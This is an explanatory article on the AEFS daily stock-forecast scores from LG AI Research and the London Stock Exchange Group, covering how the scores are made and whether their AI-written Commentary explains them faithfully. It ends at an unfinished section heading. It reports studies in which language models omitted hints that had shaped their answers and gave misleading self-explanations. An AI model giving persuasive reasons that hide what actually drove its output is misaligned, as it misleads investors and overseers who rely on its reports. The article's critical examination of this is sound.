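# The AI forecast scores for US stocks from LG AI Research and the London Stock Exchange Group

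## What are the scores, and when were they launched?

The AI-Powered Equity Forecast Score (AEFS) is a daily score from 1 to 100 for each of roughly 5,000 stocks listed in the United States. A score above 50 means the stock is forecast to rise over the next four weeks, and a score below 50 means it is forecast to fall. A language model (an AI system that produces text) writes a short explanation, called the Commentary, to accompany each score. LG AI Research, the artificial intelligence laboratory of South Korea's LG Group, builds and runs the forecasting system. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) supplies financial data for it and sells the scores to investors. The product went on sale in September 2025.

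Share prices are hard to forecast a few weeks ahead, and nearly all the figures on the accuracy of AEFS come from the two companies behind it. How much those figures can show depends partly on what a score forecasts and when customers could first receive one.

### The two companies

LG Group founded LG AI Research on 7 December 2020. LG (2020) announced it as a dedicated unit that would acquire the newest AI technology for the group and work on the group's hardest AI problems. The laboratory is still an affiliate of the group, and UPI (2026) notes that its shares do not trade on any exchange. Its main language model is called EXAONE.

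LG AI Research made forecasts before it began selling stock scores. According to *How AI Sees Through Companies*, its article explaining the scores, its researchers built models of market demand for LG Electronics and other LG companies, and in 2022 they placed near the top of the M6 financial forecasting competition. They also built the forecasts behind LQAI, an investment fund that picks large US stocks.

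LSEG owns the London Stock Exchange. It also sells market data, compiles stock indices and clears trades, and it employs more than 26,000 people. The product has little to do with the London market, because it covers American stocks and LSEG contributes data and a sales network. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Arman Sahovic, an LSEG executive for the Asia-Pacific region, told a seminar in Seoul in November 2025 that LSEG had the underlying data and LG had the modelling techniques and the language model.

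EXAONE Business Intelligence (EXAONE BI) is LG's forecasting system, and AEFS is the data product that LSEG sells, made from that system's output. News reports sometimes use the two names interchangeably. EXAONE BI consists of several AI agents, of which LG names four main ones. Each agent is a software component that carries out one stage of the work and passes the result on.

### What a customer receives

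In LSEG's fact sheet *AI-Powered Equity Forecast Score* (2026), scores above 50 indicate potential upside over the four-week forecast period, and scores below 50 suggest downside. The fact sheet does not define a score of exactly 50. In LG AI Research's launch announcement, *LG Launches 'EXAONE Business Intelligence' to Transform Global Financial Markets* (2025), a score of 50 or less suggests a decline, while in the laboratory's explanatory article 50 is neutral. The difference affects only stocks that score exactly 50, but anyone who counts correct forecasts has to decide how to count those stocks.

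The safest reading of a score is that the side of 50 it falls on gives the direction of the forecast, and its distance from 50 gives some indication of how strong the forecast is. The score is not a price target, so a 92 does not mean a forecast gain of 92 percent. The companies do not describe it as a 92 percent chance of a gain either, and reading it that way would be misleading, because in LG's own tests, forecasts for stocks that scored between 81 and 100 got the direction right 57 percent of the time.

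In LG AI Research's two examples, the data-analysis company Palantir scored 92 and the small biotechnology company Kezar Life Sciences scored 12. Four weeks later, both stock prices had moved in the direction forecast. LG published the examples after the outcomes were known, so they illustrate the scores but aren't evidence of how often the scores are right.

Each daily update moves the four-week forecast period forward by one trading day, so Tuesday's score for a stock covers almost the same period as Monday's. LG measures results over 20 days, the number of trading days in four weeks without a public holiday, so consecutive forecasts share 19 of their 20 days. A year of daily scores for one stock contains about 250 forecasts but only a dozen or so separate four-week periods, which means the number of forecasts can make the evidence look stronger than it is.

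LSEG describes the Commentary as a concise explanation of the factors behind each score, including the data used and how the system interpreted them. Accounts differ on how often customers get a new one. In its launch announcement, LG promised a commentary with each score, and the scores are daily. Two months later, The Korea Times described the service as having daily scores and weekly commentary. In July 2026, LG AI Research again wrote that scores and commentary arrived together every day. The schedule may have changed in between, or some of the descriptions may be imprecise.

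AEFS also includes scores for sectors and industries, down to the third level of the Thomson Reuters Business Classification. This scheme sorts companies by what they do, first into broad sectors and then into narrower and narrower groups. A customer can therefore compare the forecast for a chipmaker with the forecast for its wider group.

Customers receive all of this as a data file over a secure transfer connection and load it into their own software. That suits a fund company or a bank's research desk far better than a private investor. LSEG markets the product for "tactical" investing, which means adjusting a portfolio to take advantage of short-term opportunities rather than choosing shares to hold for years.

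### Which stocks have a score

At the launch, LG said the scores covered more than 5,000 US stocks a day. LSEG says they cover about 5,000, across companies of every size, as well as US industries. In July 2026, LG began using a figure of about 8,000.

The larger figure of 8,000 includes South Korean stocks, because LG had just signed an agreement with KOSCOM, a Korean financial technology company, to build a similar service for that market. *LG AI연구원·코스콤, 한국 주식시장 예측 AI 서비스 구축* (황, 2026) reported that about 2,500 of the 8,000 stocks are Korean, which leaves about 5,500 American ones. This doesn't show that the US service grew by 500 stocks, because LG may have rounded its total. If it rounded to the nearest thousand, the true total could be anywhere from 7,500 to 8,500 and the American share from 5,000 to 6,000, a range that includes the earlier figures. The public numbers don't allow a more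 precise estimate than roughly 5,000 to 5,500 US stocks.

In *Lim Woo-hyung, Director of LG AI Research*, Shin (2026) reported on a speech by the laboratory's head and wrote that the scores cover approximately 500 companies listed in New York. That is a tenth of the number LG AI Research and the London Stock Exchange Group give everywhere else, and is probably a reporting or translation error.

Digital Watch's *LSEG data and LG’s EXAONE model combine in new AI-driven stock prediction* wrongly described the stocks as around 5,000 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE). Both companies describe the coverage as US stocks, with no limit to one exchange. LG's own examples include Kezar, which was listed on Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, and Palantir, which moved there from the NYSE in 2024.

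Breadth is a large part of the sales pitch. Lee Hwa-young, who leads AI business development at LG AI Research, told the Seoul seminar that a few hundred human analysts might write about the 500 biggest companies once every three months, and that no group of people could cover 5,000 companies every day. The scores even cover nano-caps, listed companies with a very small market value, often defined as less than $50 million. Few analysts follow such companies, so a forecast for one may be more of a novelty. But their shares trade rarely and are expensive to trade, so an investor may be unable to act on a correct forecast at a price near the quoted one.

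### The launch

LG and LSEG held a ceremony at the London Stock Exchange on 19 September 2025 to mark the start of sales. LG announced it in Korea on 21 September, according to Asia Business Daily's *LSEG Launches Data Products Powered by Exaone-BI*, and in English on 22 September. Woohyung Lim, co-head of LG AI Research, called the partnership the official starting point for earning revenue from AI. The trade press article *South Korea's LG AI unveils financial AI agent* (Yoo, 2025) also reported on 22 September that the two companies had launched the system.

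LG also described EXAONE BI as the world's first financial AI agent to analyse, forecast and write reports without human intervention. In the announcement, LG said other financial AI services were less accurate or only helped with summarising, but it named none of them, so the claim is hard to check.

Two months later, on 18 November, the companies presented the service to Korean financial institutions at the British Embassy seminar in Seoul. The Korea Times reported that the service was live and that institutional clients were testing it. Digital Watch reported that the pilots were in the United States, Europe, Japan and Korea. Neither report named a paying customer. "Commercial launch" here means that LSEG had begun to offer the scores for sale and that LG was producing them daily, not that many investors had adopted them.

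September 2025 is the better launch date, although a later statement from LG implies 2026. In *LG Showcases EXAONE's Real-World Industry Impact and Latest AI Research* (2026), released in July, LG AI Research wrote that it had "officially launched" the US service with LSEG "earlier this year". It gave no month and mentioned nothing new about the product. LG may have meant a later stage of the rollout, such as the end of the trials, but its own announcement in September 2025 used the words "commercial service launch", and the service was live by that November.

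LG and LSEG have since expanded towards Korea. Jo (2026) reported in *LG AI, LSEG, Kiwoom roll out AI that explains stock picks* that they agreed with the broker Kiwoom Securities in April 2026 to offer a service to Korean retail investors. The KOSCOM agreement followed on 7 July. Lee had told the November seminar that LG also wanted to cover stocks in the United Kingdom and other markets, and to move into commodities and forecasts of company fundamentals, such as revenue and profit.

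### Some investment terms

Every claim about how well the scores work uses a few basic terms. The most basic is return, the gain or loss on an investment as a percentage of the money put in. If an investor buys a share at $100 and it rises to $103, the return is 3 percent, and any dividends add to that.

In a good year most stocks rise and almost any selection of them makes money, so a return needs to be compared with a benchmark. For large US stocks the benchmark is usually the S&P 500, an index that tracks 500 large companies. An index is a calculation that nobody can buy directly, so LG and LSEG often use SPY instead, a big exchange-traded fund (ETF) that follows the S&P 500. An ETF holds a basket of investments, and people buy and sell its shares on an exchange as they would a company's. LG's LQAI is also an ETF.

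Excess return is the return of a portfolio minus the return of its benchmark. LSEG provides a ready example. It describes a portfolio made up of 20 top-scoring stocks, with the same amount of money in each and a fresh selection every month. For 2025 LSEG reports a return of 36.92 percent for this portfolio and 16.36 percent for SPY:

36.92 − 16.36 = 20.56 percentage points of excess return

On $10,000, that would be a gain of $3,692 instead of $1,636. LSEG labels the result illustrative. It excludes fees, trading costs and slippage, which is the difference between the expected and actual price of a trade. An investor who replaced stocks monthly would have incurred these costs each time.

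A positive excess return also does not prove that the forecasts were good. It can come from a factor, a known characteristic of stocks that is associated with their returns. Small company size is one factor. Another is momentum, since stocks that have recently done well have tended, on average, to keep doing well for a while. If high scores went mostly to recent winners, a portfolio based on the scores might beat the benchmark in some years, but an investor could get much the same result from a simple momentum rule without an AI system.

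The last term, backtest, means applying a forecasting method to past data as if someone had been using it at the time. Backtests are standard practice and often the only evidence available for a new product. However, the people who run them already know how the period turned out, and that knowledge can unintentionally influence the method. The launch date is therefore important when reading the companies' figures. The main tests that LG AI Research presents cover 2020 to 2024, before the product was on sale. The 2025 portfolio in LSEG's example covers more than eight months before the launch and a little over three after, and LSEG reports a single figure for the whole year.

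## How does the system produce a score each day?

LG AI Research produces the scores overnight. After the US market closes, its system collects the latest data, forecasts how each stock will move, sets the scores and writes the Commentary. Customers receive the results five hours before the market reopens. US exchanges normally close at 4 p.m. and open at 9:30 a.m. New York time, so the results arrive at about 4:30 a.m. and the run can take at most twelve and a half hours.

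To score the chip designer Nvidia on a Tuesday evening, for example, the system takes in the stock's closing price, the day's news, and any new company filings or economic figures. It forecasts the share price over the next four weeks and turns the forecast into a score. A language model writes the explanation, and automatic checks send weak text back for rewriting. Early on Wednesday, customers receive Nvidia's score along with about 5,000 others. According to LG AI Research, AI handles every step, so no human analyst looks at the score before customers do.

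This schedule limits what a score can reflect. Many US companies publish their quarterly results shortly after the market closes or early in the morning before it opens. If Nvidia published its results at 4:20 p.m. on Tuesday, Wednesday's score could reflect them. If it published them at 7 a.m. on Wednesday, customers would already have that day's score and would have to wait until Thursday for one that included the results. LG does not say when it stops collecting data, so it is unclear how much of the evening's news is included.

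The Commentary may come out less often than the score, since accounts differ on whether it is daily or weekly. LSEG calls only the score "daily." If the Commentary is weekly, a customer could receive Thursday's score for Nvidia with an explanation from Monday.

### The data

The system uses numbers, such as share prices and economic indicators, and text, such as news articles and company filings. LG also adds figures calculated from the raw data, which it calls feature-engineered variables. One example would be how much a share price has swung over the past month.

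LG's system reads three types of report that companies listed in the US must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the market regulator. The 10-K is an annual report with audited accounts and a description of the business and its risks. The 10-Q contains unaudited accounts for one of the first three quarters of the year. The 8-K announces a major event, such as a merger or the departure of a chief executive, generally within four business days. The system also reads quarterly earnings releases and the S-1, which companies file before they first sell shares to the public.

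The system tracks the wider economy using sources such as the consumer price index (CPI), a monthly measure of US inflation. It also uses statements from the Federal Open Market Committee, the part of the US central bank that sets interest rates.

LG has not published how many news articles AEFS uses. *The AI that solves the market*, a customer story by Weights & Biases, whose software LG uses to develop its models, gives a figure of more than 5,000 a day for the system that runs LQAI, a fund that picks its stocks from an index of 500 large companies. If AEFS used the same number, it would have about one article per stock per day, and most would probably concern large companies. The scores for small companies would then depend mostly on prices, filings and economic data.

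The system also has to determine which news matters to which company. LG gives the example of a large fire at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. The fire would be a critical problem for Nvidia, but LG expects it to have very little short-term effect on Microsoft, which earns most of its revenue from cloud services and infrastructure. News about the market share of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, would matter to Microsoft but hardly at all to Nvidia. Microsoft's data centres also need chips, so a shortage lasting years could hurt it, but that risk is mostly irrelevant to a four-week forecast.

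LG says the system selects the most relevant inputs and forecasting models for each company, because companies in the same sector or industry can still differ. Nvidia and Microsoft both belong to the technology sector, so sorting news by sector would not be enough. Sorting by industry is better, and LG counts 154 industries in the classification that AEFS uses, but even two chip companies can have different suppliers and customers. LG does not explain how the system makes its selections or how often they are poor.

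### The four agents

LG names the four main agents in EXAONE BI after jobs: journalist, economist, analyst and decision-maker. The titles are only a rough guide to what the agents do. LG describes the journalist differently in its launch press release and its technical article, *How AI Sees Through Companies*.

| Agent | LG AI Research, press release | LG AI Research, technical article |
|---|---|---|
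| Journalist | Collects and organises news, company disclosures and economic data | Writes the report that explains the result |
| Economist | Makes a forecast from the journalist's data | Collects the outside data and makes the forecast |
| Analyst | Compares the forecast with internal indicators, looks for key factors and warning signs, and explains them | Combines the forecast with internal indicators and looks for key factors and warning signs |
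| Decision-maker | Compares scenarios and sets the score | Compares scenarios and sets the score |

Later descriptions mostly match the press release. In the Weights & Biases story, the journalist selects news and the analyst writes the explanations. Jo also described a "data-gathering" journalist in April 2026. The technical article may describe a different version of the system, or LG may have been inconsistent.

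In the press release, the analyst explains the key factors before the decision-maker sets the score, so the explanation could influence the score. In the technical article, the journalist reports on the other agents' reasoning after they have finished it. To judge whether the Commentary gives the real reasons for a score, a customer would need to know which order LG uses.

In both versions, the agents depend on each other's work. If the agent that collects the data misses the TSMC fire, the forecast won't account for it, and the later agents may have no way to detect the omission. LG says the agents also use past outcomes and specialised tools to improve their work, but gives no details.

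### GanphA and the research behind it

EXAONE BI is built on GanphA, which LG calls its "corporate analysis agent". GanphA does the core analysis and forecasting, and EXAONE BI turns that work into something customers can use. Weights & Biases calls GanphA "EXAONE-GanphA" and describes it as a modular framework with the four agents above. LG uses GanphA for both LQAI and the stock scores, and Weights & Biases mentions supply chains and strategic planning as other possible uses. The language model that reads the news and filings also writes the explanations.

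LG does not appear to have published a paper on GanphA as a whole, but its researchers have published several on how to combine text with numbers in a forecast, which GanphA has to do. Wonbin Ahn, Tae Yoon Lim and Hwanil Choi, who all co-wrote the first paper below, presented a poster on EXAONE BI at LG AI Research's March event, *LG AI INSIGHT 2026* (2026). The papers are therefore a good guide to how the team thinks, although the product may work differently.

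In *FinTexTS*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built a dataset that pairs financial text with time series (measurements in order of time, such as daily share prices). They matched the two by meaning and at several levels. The TSMC example shows why this is useful, because an article about the fire might never mention Nvidia, and a search for that name would then miss it.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Fusion for Time Series*, found that simple ways of adding text to a forecasting model often gave worse results than using the numbers alone. They blamed a lack of control over what the text contributes, and argued for limiting that contribution. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Information Routing for Multimodal Time Series Forecasting*, proposed another approach, in which text is more than an additional input. LG and LSEG present the use of news and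 filings as a strength of the product, but the team's own research suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how the system uses them.

### Making the forecast

Weights & Biases lists mixed-frequency and ensemble methods among LG's forecasting techniques. Mixed-frequency methods use each kind of data as often as it arrives. Nvidia has a new share price every trading day, the US has a new inflation figure every month, and Nvidia publishes new accounts every quarter. Averaging the daily prices over each quarter to match the accounts would lose the recent movements that may matter most over four weeks.

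The numbers in the following example are invented, and LG's real models are much more complicated. Suppose a model forecasts a stock's four-week return from three inputs:

- **Daily:** the share price has risen 5 percent over the past month. The model multiplies this by 0.2, which adds 1.0 percentage point to the forecast.
- **Monthly:** inflation was 0.2 points higher than expected. The model multiplies this by −3, which takes away 0.6 points.
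- **Quarterly:** revenue was 4 percent higher than expected. The model multiplies this by 0.5, which adds 2.0 points.

1.0 − 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.4 percent

By the next day, the stock's gain over the past month has shrunk to 4 percent. The inflation and revenue figures are the same as before, so the forecast falls only slightly:

0.8 − 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.2 percent

A forecast like this moves a little each day with the share price and can jump when the company publishes new accounts.

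An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models. Suppose that on the first day a second model, which reads the news, forecasts a gain of 0.6 percent, and a third, which looks only at past prices, forecasts a loss of 0.9 percent. The simplest ensemble takes the average:

(2.4 + 0.6 − 0.9) ÷ 3 = 0.7 percent

If the stock then rises by 1.0 percent, the three models' forecasts are off by 1.4, 0.4 and 1.9 points, but the ensemble's is off by only 0.3. The first forecast was too high and the other two were too low, so the errors partly cancelled. An average can do worse than its best model, but its error is never larger than the average error of its models. Averaging helps much less when all the models make the same mistake. If none of the forecasts for Nvidia reflected the TSMC fire, averaging them would not fix that.

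The combined forecast also depends on each model's weight. If the first model counted for 50 percent, the second for 30 percent and the third for 20 percent, the forecast would be 1.2 percent instead of 0.7. LG has not said which models it combines for AEFS, how it weights them or how often it retrains them.

### EXAONE Forecast

One model LG has named is EXAONE Forecast, a time-series foundation model. LG trained it on a very large collection of time series so that it could forecast new ones without separate training for each. The Investor reported in August 2026 that this single model can handle data from finance, energy, manufacturing and healthcare. LG companies already use it to forecast product demand and raw material prices.

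The stock forecasting service also uses EXAONE Forecast, according to *LG '엑사원', 산업 데이터 예측 세계 1위⋯구글·알리바바 제쳐* (황, 2026), published the same month. In September, *LG, 산업 현장 파고드는 '전문가 AI' 공개⋯자율공장 정조준* (황, 2026) described the model as part of EXAONE BI. LG did not mention the model when it launched the product in September 2025, so the early scores, and LG's tests on data from 2020 to 2024, may have come from a different forecasting model.

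On 7 August 2026, LG announced that EXAONE Forecast had come first in the "zero-shot" category of GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark for forecasting models. It also came second in a category for AI agents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG's 'EXAONE' Tops Global Industry-Specialized AI for Tabular and Time Series Data*.

Aksu, Woo and colleagues (2024) created the *GIFT-Eval* benchmark at the software company Salesforce. It contains about 144,000 time series from seven fields, including energy, healthcare, transport and sales as well as economics and finance. It tests models on 97 combinations of dataset, data frequency and forecast length, and compares each model's errors with those of a simple method called seasonal naive, which repeats the value from the same point in the last cycle. For example, this method might forecast that a city will use as much electricity this Monday as it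 did last Monday.

A result of 1 means that a model did as well as the simple seasonal naive method, and lower is better. In *Chronicle* (2026), a paper about a model that handles both text and time series, one version of the model scored 0.978 for single-value forecasts, about 2 percent better than seasonal naive. After further training that included text and time series together, the model got better at tasks that combined them, but its forecast score rose to 1.053, about 5 percent worse than seasonal naive. The news reports on EXAONE Forecast gave its rank but not its score, so it is hard to tell how large its lead was.

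"Zero-shot" also has a narrower meaning than the news reports suggest. The Investor defined it as forecasting data from an unfamiliar field without additional training. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, defines it as forecasting a series without adjusting the model to that series. Under this definition, the model's original training could still have included the same data. The Asia Business Daily reported that LG trained EXAONE Forecast on simulated data. If LG used nothing else, the model was probably not trained on the test data.

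First place on GIFT-Eval is good evidence that EXAONE Forecast is a strong general forecasting model, but weak evidence that it can predict stock returns, partly because the benchmark measures the size of forecast errors and not whether the direction was right. Suppose a share costs $100 today and $101 in four weeks. One model forecasts $99 and another forecasts $106. The first has the smaller error, $2 against $5, but a customer of AEFS would have been better off with the second because it correctly forecast a rise.

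Stock returns are also harder to predict than most of the data in the benchmark. Aksu and colleagues found that the economic and financial series in GIFT-Eval had stronger trends than those in any other field. A model can do well on such data by continuing the trend, but stock returns have much weaker trends. LG writes that forecasting a stock's direction four weeks ahead is typically no better than a coin toss.

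The main reason for this is competition among investors. A forecast of electricity demand can be useful even if everyone else has made the same forecast. But if most investors already expect Nvidia's sales to rise, they have probably bought the shares and pushed up the price. To make money, a forecaster has to know something the price does not yet reflect.

*Investor's Last Exam* (2026) tested AI agents by having them research companies and make forecasts, then trading stocks on those forecasts from March to August 2026. The Chinese model Kimi earned 7.15 percent and Anthropic's Opus earned 6.39 percent, even though Opus had the higher research score. A higher research score therefore did not guarantee a higher return, but the difference in returns is small and covers only six months, so it does not show that Kimi is the better investor.

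GIFT-Eval also tests EXAONE Forecast on its own. AEFS adds news, filings and the work of several agents, which could make its forecasts better or worse than the model's own.

### From a forecast to a score

The last step turns the forecast into a number from 1 to 100. Neither LG nor LSEG has published a formula for this, and descriptions of the score vary. The Korea Times' *LG, LSEG launch AI-powered equity forecast service* (2025) describes it as a prediction of the expected return, LSEG as "potential upside", and LG's technical article as an overall outlook.

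LG says a score above 50 means a stock should rise. Scores based on ranking the stocks by forecast would not fit this statement. With a ranking, a stock whose forecast was better than those of 70 percent of the others would score about 70, and about half of all stocks would score above 50 every day, even if the system expected nearly the whole market to fall.

The system could instead use a fixed scale. For example, a forecast return of zero could equal 50, with each percentage point adding or subtracting 10. A forecast gain of 1.2 percent would then become a score of 62, and almost every score could be below 50 before a market crash. The score could also be based on the probability of a rise, or the decision-maker agent could choose it by weighing different scenarios without a fixed formula.

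If the score is a ranking, a stock could rise from 60 to 70 just because the forecasts for other stocks got worse, whereas on a fixed scale the same rise would mean that the stock's own forecast had improved. Customers could look for signs of which method is used by counting how many stocks score above 50 each day. If the share stayed close to half in both rising and falling markets, the score would probably be a ranking.

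## Does the written commentary explain the score?

LG and LSEG present the Commentary as the reasons behind each score, but neither has published evidence that it gives the real reasons. LG checks the Commentary's quality by looking for invented facts and weak writing, so a Commentary could pass every check without mentioning what drove the forecast.

### What the companies claim

LSEG lists risk management among the uses of AEFS. It suggests that customers use the explanations to validate their investment decisions and to strengthen compliance with the law and their own rules. LG AI Research argues that institutional investors want systems they can understand and that regulators want models that firms can explain. It says that writing a rationale for every score builds this transparency into the product.

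LG also expects the reasoning in the text to give customers more confidence in the score, and concedes that a score of 92 alone might not inspire much. LG's Choi told Weights & Biases that explanations in ordinary language help people understand and trust the AI's decisions.

That extra trust is a benefit only if customers have good grounds for it. If a fund files the Commentary as its reason for buying a stock, but the score was based on something the Commentary doesn't describe, its records are misleading even if every sentence in them is true.

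### Correct, persuasive and faithful

An explanation is factually correct if its statements are true, persuasive if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it states what produced the model's output. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) points out that an explanation can sound reasonable without reflecting how the model reached its decision.

The launch announcement carried by Zawya gave earnings and sentiment as examples of the "key drivers" that a Commentary highlights. The following example shows how a Commentary about earnings could go wrong. The company and all the numbers are invented.

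Harlow Pumps reported revenue 6 percent higher than analysts expected, and its share price has risen 14 percent in the past month. The system forecasts a further gain of 3.5 percent and gives the stock a score of 85. The Commentary reads: "Harlow's revenue beat expectations by 6 percent, a sign of strong demand that should support the shares."

The Commentary gives the right revenue figure and makes a sensible, persuasive argument, but it doesn't faithfully reflect how the forecasting model produced the score, which depended almost entirely on the share price. The score would have been 83 if revenue had only met expectations, and 59 if the share price had been flat.

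An investor who believed the commentary would watch for bad news about Harlow's sales and might ignore a fall in the share price, although the fall would affect the score far more. A fund that already owned many recent winners might also buy Harlow to diversify and end up with another recent winner.

The example doesn't show that AEFS works this way. LG reports that its scores are largely independent of momentum, but recent prices could still strongly affect the scores of some stocks even if the correlation across thousands of stocks is low.

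### LG's quality checks

LG acknowledges that language models hallucinate, which means that they produce false statements that sound authoritative. Once a model has drafted a Commentary, an automatic system checks four things:

1. The text contains enough information.
2. It has no invented facts.
3. It shows an accurate understanding of the company.
4. It gives appropriate supporting evidence.

If a draft fails on any point, the system uses the evaluation to generate a new version, and repeats this until the text meets LG's internal standards. LG has not published those standards or said how often drafts fail. LG says the scores also go through several stages of evaluation, but it describes only the checks on the text.

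The Commentary on Harlow could pass all four checks because its revenue figure is specific, true, relevant to the company's business, and supported by an earnings release. A draft containing only "the shares have risen a lot recently" would be more faithful, but might fail for lack of information and evidence. The next version might add the revenue figure and pass. Rewriting could therefore make a Commentary less faithful while improving it by every standard LG describes.

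The evidence check comes closest to a test of faithfulness, but evidence can support a statement about a company without having affected the score. When LG AI Research announced the planned Korean service in July 2026, it promised that it and KOSCOM would keep evaluating "the validity of the evidence used to generate forecast scores". The announcement gives no method, so this could mean measuring how much each piece of evidence changed a score, which would test faithfulness, or only checking that the data are sound.

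### The two methods LG cites

LG says its checks draw on two research papers, but doesn't say how closely it follows them. One, *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), is about predicting what people will think of a text. The researchers had a language model answer nine questions about a conversation between a user and an AI assistant. The questions covered qualities such as naturalness, conciseness and the use of citations, as well as how satisfied the user would be overall. For each question, the model gave a probability for every possible answer. A small neural network then adjusted these probabilities to match how individual human judges score, since some give higher marks than others.

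The researchers trained the network on 741 ratings of 250 artificial conversations about computer support, then tested it on conversations with real people. Its predictions of overall satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 4, were typically off by less than half a point, about half the error of the language model without the adjustment. LG would need human ratings of its own Commentaries to get the same benefit, and it doesn't mention collecting any.

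This method can detect a vague, wordy or poorly sourced Commentary. However, it predicts readers' opinions, and a reader of the Harlow text cannot know that the share price drove the score, so the method would miss the problem too.

The other method, *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024), looks for invented facts. It shows one or more language models only the answer a model gave and asks them several times to work out the question. If the reconstructed questions differ too much from the original, the method flags the answer as a likely hallucination. For example, if a model lists the wrong actors for a film, the question reconstructed from that list may be about a different film.

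In one test, the Llama-2 model gave wrong answers to 87 percent of questions about film casts. The method sorted right answers from wrong ones with a balanced accuracy of 81 percent, which is the average of its success rates on the two groups. Guessing would score 50 percent. Yehuda and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail, and compare it to questioning a witness, who may tell the same false story every time.

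A Commentary that confused Harlow with another company might fail this test. The actual Harlow text would probably pass, because its facts are true and the question inferred from them would be about Harlow. Neither method examines the forecasting model, so neither can show whether revenue or the share price produced the score.

### Do language models give their real reasons?

Researchers can test the faithfulness of a model's explanation by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), earlier studies by Turpin and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues found that models often left out hints that had clearly influenced them.

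*Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out their thinking before giving a final answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged the hints in 93 percent of its thinking but in none of its final answers. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the figures were 97.8 and 5.3 percent. These rates come from a keyword search and are approximate. Even the study's overall faithfulness rate was 69.7 percent with one method of classifying the texts and 82.6 percent with another.

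*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that models mentioned a hint in their thinking but not in their answer in 38.7 to 72.2 percent of cases, depending on the type of hint. Models that thought longer did no better. An AEFS customer sees only the finished Commentary, the equivalent of the final answer.

Researchers planted the hints in these experiments, and a stock forecast normally contains nothing like them. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) changed the inputs in more ordinary ways and got more encouraging results. They gave 18 models cases such as a description of a patient, and asked whether the patient had heart disease. Other models then tried to predict each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing its explanation of the original answer.

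They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (100 − accuracy without)

For example, if explanations raised accuracy from 70 to 79 percent, they would have added 9 of the 30 points needed to reach 100 percent, for a result of 30 percent. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the models scored between 11 and 37 percent, so their explanations contained information about how they made decisions.

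But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, explaining that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

The explanations were also less useful when a different model wrote them. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9 to 31.7 percent. This matters for AEFS because its forecasts come at least partly from models that work with numbers, while a language model writes the text. That language model may explain the forecast little better than an outsider could, unless LG gives it a record of what moved the forecast.

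The writer of a Commentary also has to pick out relevant news, and can easily mistake a story on the right subject for a cause. *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to look for the news behind price changes in contracts on future events. One contract, on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000, fell from 0.320 to 0.225. The model gave most weight to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. It often picked the same article for other Ethereum contracts, whether their prices had risen or fallen.

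### Measuring what moved the forecast

A more direct approach is to calculate how much each input contributed to the forecast. The best-known method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. In forecasting, they divide the difference between this forecast and a typical one among the inputs.

For Harlow, suppose the model can run with or without each of the two inputs, using a typical value in place of a missing one:

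| Inputs | Forecast return |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 percent |
| Revenue only | 0.9 percent |
| Share price only | 3.3 percent |
| Both | 3.5 percent |

Adding the share price raises the forecast by 2.8 points if revenue is missing (3.3 − 0.5) and by 2.6 if revenue is present (3.5 − 0.9). The share price's Shapley value is the average of the two, 2.7 points. Revenue adds 0.4 points without the share price and 0.2 with it, so its Shapley value is 0.3. The two values add up to the full difference of 3.0 points (3.5 − 0.5), and the share price accounts for 90 percent of it.

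With more inputs, the method averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added. Thirty inputs can form more than a billion combinations, so software such as SHAP uses shortcuts or estimates. Applying the method to AEFS would be even harder, because its inputs include news articles and several agents work on each score.

Shapley values have limits even when they are calculated exactly. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to explain a system that predicts whether borrowers will default. Eight inputs appeared in both methods' top ten, but in a different order, and LIME's top input ranked eleventh in SHAP.

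Overlapping inputs cause another problem. In the same system, a borrower's past defaults seemed to have almost no effect because the loan's grade already reflected them. An explanation that left out past defaults would describe the model accurately but mislead readers about the decision. A stock's price and the news about it overlap in a similar way.

An explanation can also be wrong when it is based on the right numbers. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the four largest contributions to each prediction and told it to explain them. One applicant with an income of $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000, and the system put the risk of default at 94 percent. The size of the loan was by far the biggest reason, but it was missing from the text. Age, income and the purpose of the loan were listed as reasons for the high risk, although all three had lowered it. This single case doesn't show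 how often such errors occur, but something very similar could happen with a stock score.

Pratama and Tseng suggest checking automatically that the text mentions only factors supplied to the language model, gives the right direction for each factor's effect, and includes the most important factor. Their faulty text would have failed all three checks. LG could add them to its own checks if it measures how much each factor contributes to the score.

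Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions*, showed that a more careful design can produce accurate commentary on stock forecasts. They trained a model to forecast returns one month ahead from 30 characteristics, such as momentum and trading volume, and used SHAP to track how much the model relied on each. When a language model had to find the trends in the raw SHAP figures itself, 69.6 percent of its factual claims matched the evidence, compared with 99.6 percent when ordinary software worked out the trends and comparisons first.

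The researchers checked only a structured list of claims that accompanied each text, so the result doesn't cover every sentence. The texts also scored only about 2 out of 5 for combining the evidence into a coherent interpretation. A company that wants its explanations to read well may be reluctant to accept such a low score.

### What the Commentary can still do

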